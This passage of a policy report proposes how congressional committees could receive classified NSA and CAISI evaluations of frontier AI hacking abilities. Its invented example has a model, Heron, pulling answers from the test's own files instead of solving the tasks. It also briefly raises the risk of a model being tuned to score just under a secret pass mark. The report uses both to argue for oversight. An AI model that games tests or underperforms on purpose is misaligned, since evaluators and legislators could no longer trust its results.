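Adding the Commerce and Science committees to a list of recipients would help only if the NSA had to write a report. Earlier secrecy laws create this kind of duty in several ways, which differ most in what happens to an agency that ignores it.

### The cases side by side

| Secret document | Who writes it | Direction | Legal force | Who reads it | What the public sees | If the agency ignores the rule |
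|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified Schedule of Authorizations | Intelligence committees | Congress → agencies | Law, through section 102 | Members, the President, and agencies for their own parts | The clause and one yearly total | Its spending may be unlawful |
| Rest of today's annexes | Intelligence and defence committees | Congress → agencies | Mostly committee direction | Members and the agencies concerned | That an annex exists | Committees may cut its next budget |
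| Defence authorisation annexes, fiscal 1991–2002 | Armed services committees | Congress → Pentagon | All of it law, in Congress's view | Members and the Pentagon | The incorporation provision | It breaks a statute, but hardly anyone could sue |
| Notices about foreign forces, fiscal 2016 | Congress set the terms; the Pentagon wrote the notices | Both ways | Law, through section 8121 | Congress, as the secret document prescribed | The condition on spending | It loses authority to spend the money |
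| Phone-records papers, 2009 and 2011 | Justice Department | Agency → Congress | None | Members whose committee offered the paper | Nothing until the 2013 leaks | No penalty |
| Weapons test reports | The Pentagon's testing director | Agency → Congress | A statute requires the report | The Secretary and four committees | A yearly unclassified summary | Full production must wait |
| Totals of software flaws | Director of National Intelligence | Agency → Congress | A statute requires the report | Intelligence committees | The number of flaws disclosed | No stated penalty |
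| AI evaluations under the June order | The NSA and other agencies | Stays in the executive branch | No duty to report | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No results from the classified process | There is no rule to ignore |

Congress can usually enforce its instructions through its control of the budget, but agencies face no penalty for failing to submit most of the reports it wants. The exceptions are the weapons test reports and the notices about foreign forces, and an AI reporting law could borrow from both.

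### A design from existing parts

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a classified annex on AI evaluations. The nearest proposal is in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026). She accepts that some technical details of the tests should stay secret, but she wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with an unclassified summary for Congress. Her proposal doesn't give any committee the secret results. De Mooy also cites a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. A bad test score would not necessarily count as an incident.

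The design below is therefore original to this report, though it combines clauses that Congress has used for other secrets. No legislator appears to have proposed it.

A permanent public law would require the NSA's director and the head of CAISI to report whenever either organisation finished testing an unreleased American model or ran out of time to do so. The law would require them to send the report to both intelligence committees, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. If the law named only the intelligence committees, a chair could keep the report from other members, as the House committee's chair did with the 2011 phone-records paper. As with weapons tests, the committees would receive the same document as the agency's leaders, at the same time.

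The annex would hold whatever might help an attacker, or a developer trying to tune a model to score just below the pass mark. It would describe in detail the hacking skills to test, set the pass mark, and give instructions for reporting results from live government networks. A second public sentence would give those pages, and no others, the force of law. As with the secret budget schedule, the committees would have to finish them before Congress voted. The NSA could still change the pass mark between annexes if it told the committees within seven days. Congress often lets agencies update figures this way.

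After each test, the agency would send the committees a classified report. If a model crossed the threshold, they would get a one-page notice within three days and the full report within seven. The report would give the score and its margin of error, the test conditions, whether the safeguards were on, and any doubts the testers had. It would leave out model weights and training methods. The transcripts would stay at the NSA, where committee staff could read them.

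Each of the four committees would employ at least two cleared aides with technical training, and any member reading a report could bring one. An agency that wanted to exclude the aide would have to object in writing, as Kitrosser proposed for intelligence briefings.

Every quarter, the government would publish how many models it tested, how many met the threshold, and how many tests it failed to finish. It would not name the models.

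If a report was overdue, part of the responsible director's office budget would stay frozen until it arrived. Freezing the testing budget instead would stop the work that Congress wanted to hear about.

The committees could not block a model's release, since a committee veto would conflict with *Chadha*. Members who disliked what they read could question officials, change budgets or propose a law.

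### An invented model, day by day

The AI model Heron, the company that makes it, and all the dates and scores here are invented. Suppose the annex sets the pass mark at 30 of 50 hacking tasks, or 60%.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March (day 1) | The developer gives the NSA a version of Heron without safeguards | The NSA |
| 12 March (day 12) | Heron solves 34 tasks, or 68%, and the NSA's director declares it a covered frontier model | The developer learns the verdict but not the pass mark |
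| 15 March (day 15) | The NSA sends its one-page notice | Four committees |
| 19 March (day 19) | The NSA sends the full report | Four committees |
| 23 March (day 23) | A senator objects to the verdict | The NSA and the committees |
| 30 March (day 30) | The NSA answers, and its period of access ends | The committees |
| 31 March (day 31) | The developer releases Heron to trusted partners | The partners |
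| 15 April | The government publishes its quarterly numbers: six models tested, one over the threshold, none unfinished | Everyone |

The senator objects because an aide has read the transcripts, and in five of its 34 successes Heron seems to have found the answer in the test's own files instead of breaking into the practice system. Without those five, its score would be 29 out of 50, or 58%, which is below the pass mark.

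The NSA checks and agrees about three of the five. Heron's score drops to 31 out of 50, or 62%, so the verdict doesn't change. But the aide also points out that a 50-task test has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so it can't reliably distinguish a 62% model from a 60% one. The committees use the next annex to order a longer test.

The senator cannot discuss any of this in public. The public learns only that an unnamed model, in this case Heron, met the threshold that quarter. People might guess which model it was if only one company was visibly holding one back at the time. That risk seems tolerable, because knowing the name would not help anyone carry out an attack.

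De Mooy would tell the public more by requiring the government to announce promptly, with a reason, any restriction on a model that results from a review. That is a sensible addition for cases like the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when customers notice immediately that a product has disappeared. Heron's developer faced no restriction beyond the programme's normal delay, so the rule would not apply to it.

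### Rudesill's rules for secret law

The annex's pass mark would be a small piece of secret law, because the NSA would have to apply it and the public could not read it. Rudesill proposed five rules for a country that decides to tolerate some secret law, and the Heron design meets some of them better than others.

The first rule is that public law is supreme, so a secret text should not give the government more power than a reader of the public law would expect. The design follows this rule as long as the annex covers only how agencies test and report. A provision in the annex that let the NSA delay a model's release would break it, so the public law should state that the annex gives no agency any power over developers.

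Rudesill also wants the government to announce secret law when it makes it, and to explain the legal basis as fully as it safely can. *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* gives the example of a "bell ringer", a public notice that the Justice Department has issued a secret legal opinion, which would let citizens ask Congress to review it. Rudesill thinks Congress already gives good public notice of annexes, because anyone can read the sentences that give them force. The government could also publish the number of pages in an annex, how many provisions it contains and how long they last, as Rudesill suggested in 2017, and doing so for the AI annex would take almost no effort.

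The administration does worse here, because it has not published even its unclassified framework.

An expiry date would be easy to add to the annex. Rudesill proposes ending all secret law after two or four years, the length of one Congress or one presidential term, so that officials who inherit a secret rule must decide whether to keep it. Two years is the better choice for an AI benchmark, and may be too long. The public reporting duty should not expire with the annex, because a Congress that failed to pass its yearly bills would then also lose the reports.

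Under the rule on review, each branch should have its own checks, so that no agency or branch makes secret law that only it knows about, and Congress should see all secret law. Under this design, the committees would see the pass mark and every verdict, but within the executive the NSA would still be checking its own work. A developer would also have no independent body to appeal to. De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to a different government authority. The Heron timetable leaves no time for an appeal before day 31, so a developer would have to either wait or release the model to its partners while the appeal continued.

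### Secret thresholds and private companies

The remaining rule, which Rudesill calls the Anti-Kafka Principle, is the hardest to satisfy. Under it, the government may never create secret crimes or use secret law to impose other duties on the public. An annex for a spy agency's budget easily meets this rule because only officials have to obey it. An AI threshold is also addressed to the NSA, but it affects what private companies do with their products.

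The threshold formally imposes no duty on them, because the June order disclaims any licence requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt.

Critics on both left and right think participation is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress on the left, relies heavily on the case of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had limited that model's launch at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. No one has shown that OpenAI had a legal duty to wait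 for approval, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

The administration had not yet finished its framework, so these events do not show that it used the secret threshold to apply pressure. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But a company that cannot see the threshold and fears punishment for ignoring it will probably treat it as binding. Voluntary participation satisfies Rudesill's rule only if a developer can decline without being punished.

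Congress could reduce the problem by publishing more of the standard. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. An AI law could likewise name the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a covered designation and set a public screen so that developers know when to expect a request for testing. The tasks and the pass mark would stay in the annex.

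Models are usually screened by the amount of computation used in training. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. A developer knows roughly how much computation its model will use before training begins. But computation is a poor measure of danger, as De Mooy explains, because more efficient methods produce more capable models with the same amount, and later fine-tuning can add new abilities with little extra computation. A threshold can help decide which models to test, but the tests are still necessary.

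The law should also forbid agencies from penalising a company for declining a test, or from restricting a model merely because it crossed a secret threshold. An official who wanted to restrict Heron would then need a separate legal power and a written reason. This would not remove the pressure entirely, because an official could still act on the secret score and cite export controls, but it would give the company and the committees a specific justification to dispute.

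### Yearly bills and frequent releases

Oversight based only on the yearly annex would be too slow for models that become outdated within months, and it would lapse whenever Congress failed to pass the bill.

Putting the reporting duty in permanent law would solve most of this, because a finished test would trigger a report whether or not Congress had passed that year's bill. The NSA could move the pass mark to account for new abilities. The law should also treat a substantially changed model as a new one, since a developer could retrain Heron in April after the NSA tested it in March.

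Testers may find it harder than legislators to keep up. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observed that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. The same is true of the 30 days of access in the June order. The Heron design therefore makes agencies report unfinished tests and include them in the public numbers. If unfinished tests rose from none to four in a quarter, legislators would have good reason to ask whether the testers needed more staff.

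### Whether legislators could use the reports

Without its two technical aides, a committee would probably have accepted Heron's 68%. The aides' job is to find problems like the five dubious successes, and they would need access to the transcripts to find them.

Hiring them would be slow. Khan warns that using the government's secret expertise to evaluate models requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that "do not currently exist in usable form", and that these problems may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Khan was writing about agencies, but the Commerce and Science committees would face the same problems, since they are less used to handling such material than the intelligence committees are. Both committees could start by using the intelligence committees' secure rooms and borrowing specialists from the GAO.

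Few members read the annexes they already have, and better staff would not make them curious. They are more likely to read a one-page notice that arrives only when a model crosses the threshold than a long annual annex, and a public count gives constituents and journalists a reason to ask members what they know. Even so, a handful of members would most likely follow the reports closely and the rest would rely on those members.

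### Whether companies would withdraw

Developers might stop submitting models if four committees were going to read the results. The Congressional Research Service has noted that the voluntary programme could have gaps if major developers decline to join, and that companies that join may face more probing questions about how their models work. A leak from Congress about an unreleased model could seriously harm its developer.

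Leaving weights and training methods out of the annex limits what could leak. The annex would also help a developer that thinks the government has treated it unfairly, because legislators could check the evidence. If the Commerce Department threatened to suspend Heron, for example, the committees would already have a written record of the NSA's findings and doubts.

Congress could also use Pentagon purchasing as an incentive, by requiring the NSA to evaluate a model before the Pentagon puts the model on its classified networks. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, according to Vincent.

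That incentive would do little to keep Anthropic in the programme, because the company is in a long dispute with the department. It would also make testing less voluntary for the companies it does influence, although a customer's insistence on testing what it buys is easier to justify than a regulator's secret rule.

Reports to Congress seem unlikely to drive companies away. The companies have already accepted testing by the NSA, and the Commerce Department can do them far more damage than a committee can. But no developer has said publicly how it would respond, so a sensible law would start with short reports and add detail once the committees had shown they could keep secrets.

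### When an agency holds back a result

The Information reported that the administration withheld key documents about the testing framework even after its agreement with Protect Democracy. A President could likewise withhold required reports from committees, citing the constitutional power over secrets that both Presidents Bush claimed.

Officials could also soften a report before sending it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that officials at CAISI, under its new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story rests on unnamed sources and does not show that anyone changed a result. But the reported request makes simultaneous delivery more important, because a White House office that saw a report a week before the committees would have time to ask for changes.

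De Mooy suggests several consequences when an agency misses a report. The agency would have to notify its inspector general or Congress, and publish a log of any waivers it had used instead of reporting. If the lapses continued, the programme's legal authority would expire unless Congress renewed it. Expiry is a weak threat because the present programme rests on an executive order, and an administration that disliked the law could go back to relying on that order. Freezing part of the director's office budget is more likely to work, but appropriators would have to repeat the condition each year.

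All these penalties work only if the committees know a report is missing. If they receive no notice about Heron, they cannot tell whether the model passed easily, the NSA never tested it or an official suppressed the result. The law should therefore let developers tell the committees directly that they have handed over a model, even if their confidentiality agreements with the government forbid it. Committee staff could then compare the developers' list with the NSA's.

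### What outside researchers would lose

A benchmark helps researchers most when everyone can use it. If two laboratories run the same public tasks, they can compare their models and look for mistakes in each other's work. They can do neither with a secret benchmark, and a classified report to four committees would not help them.

The reporting law could protect some of this shared work by stating that the classified process does not stop CAISI from publishing scores on public benchmarks after a model's release. The NSA could also publish old tasks once most models could solve them and the flaws those tasks relied on had been fixed. Researchers could then check, a year or two late, whether the secret test had measured what the NSA thought it did.

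Khan's analysis of OpenAI's plan suggests an approach in which developers would publish their safety reports with sensitive passages removed, and a regulator would hold the complete version to check that the removals were justified. Under the same approach, the NSA would publish a redacted version of each evaluation after release and give the committees the full text. Committee members could not publish the removed passages, but they could tell the agency if it had cut too much.

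The secrecy could also affect other countries' work. Britain's AI Security Institute has been the best public source on the hacking abilities of American models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, researchers could lose Britain's results as well as CAISI's, and Congress would lose an independent check on the NSA.

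### Outside assessors

Under the June order, the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director then decides which models are covered, as IAPS, an AI policy think tank, explained. An error in the test could therefore pass through the whole process without anyone outside the agency noticing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes having someone else handle the middle of the process.

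The assessors would be federally funded research and development centres. These are laboratories that universities or other contractors run for a government sponsor. Liu names four with experience of secret work: centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The fuller text, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out five steps:

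1. The officials named in the June order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a suitable centre.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
4. It sends its sponsor agency a classified report with its methods, results and the limits of the test. For each standard, it reports that the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined".
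5. The NSA's director reads the report and makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" verdict would have suited Heron, whose corrected score was within the margin of error, but a yes-or-no rule required the NSA to call it covered.

Liu takes the model from FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk. Liu estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, as a starting point for planning. Both figures are small by the Pentagon's standards, but Liu suggests a one-year pilot if it can't find the full amount.

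Liu also expects outside assessors to help keep developers in the programme. A company currently cannot see the tests or check that the NSA applies them equally to its competitors, so it has little reason to trust the results. An assessor could not show the company the tasks, but could vouch that all developers had faced the same ones.

The proposal argues convincingly that the centres are independent of AI companies, which do not fund them. The centres' sponsoring agreements also make it hard for them to take company money. The case for their independence from the government is weaker. Such centres depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with their sponsor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). Congress intends that relationship to produce objective advice, and it may often do so. But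 a centre that repeatedly embarrassed the Pentagon would be criticising its main funder. When Hegseth cut the weapons-testing office in 2025, he also ended the support it received from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the parent of one of Liu's four assessors.

Liu's proposal would send the report only to the sponsor agency, so legislators would learn no more than they do now. Two changes would combine it with the Heron design. The centre would send its report to the four committees and its sponsor at the same time, and an NSA director who overruled the centre would have to give the committees written reasons within seven days. A centre would still have reason to worry about its next contract, but its sponsor could no longer keep the report from the committees.
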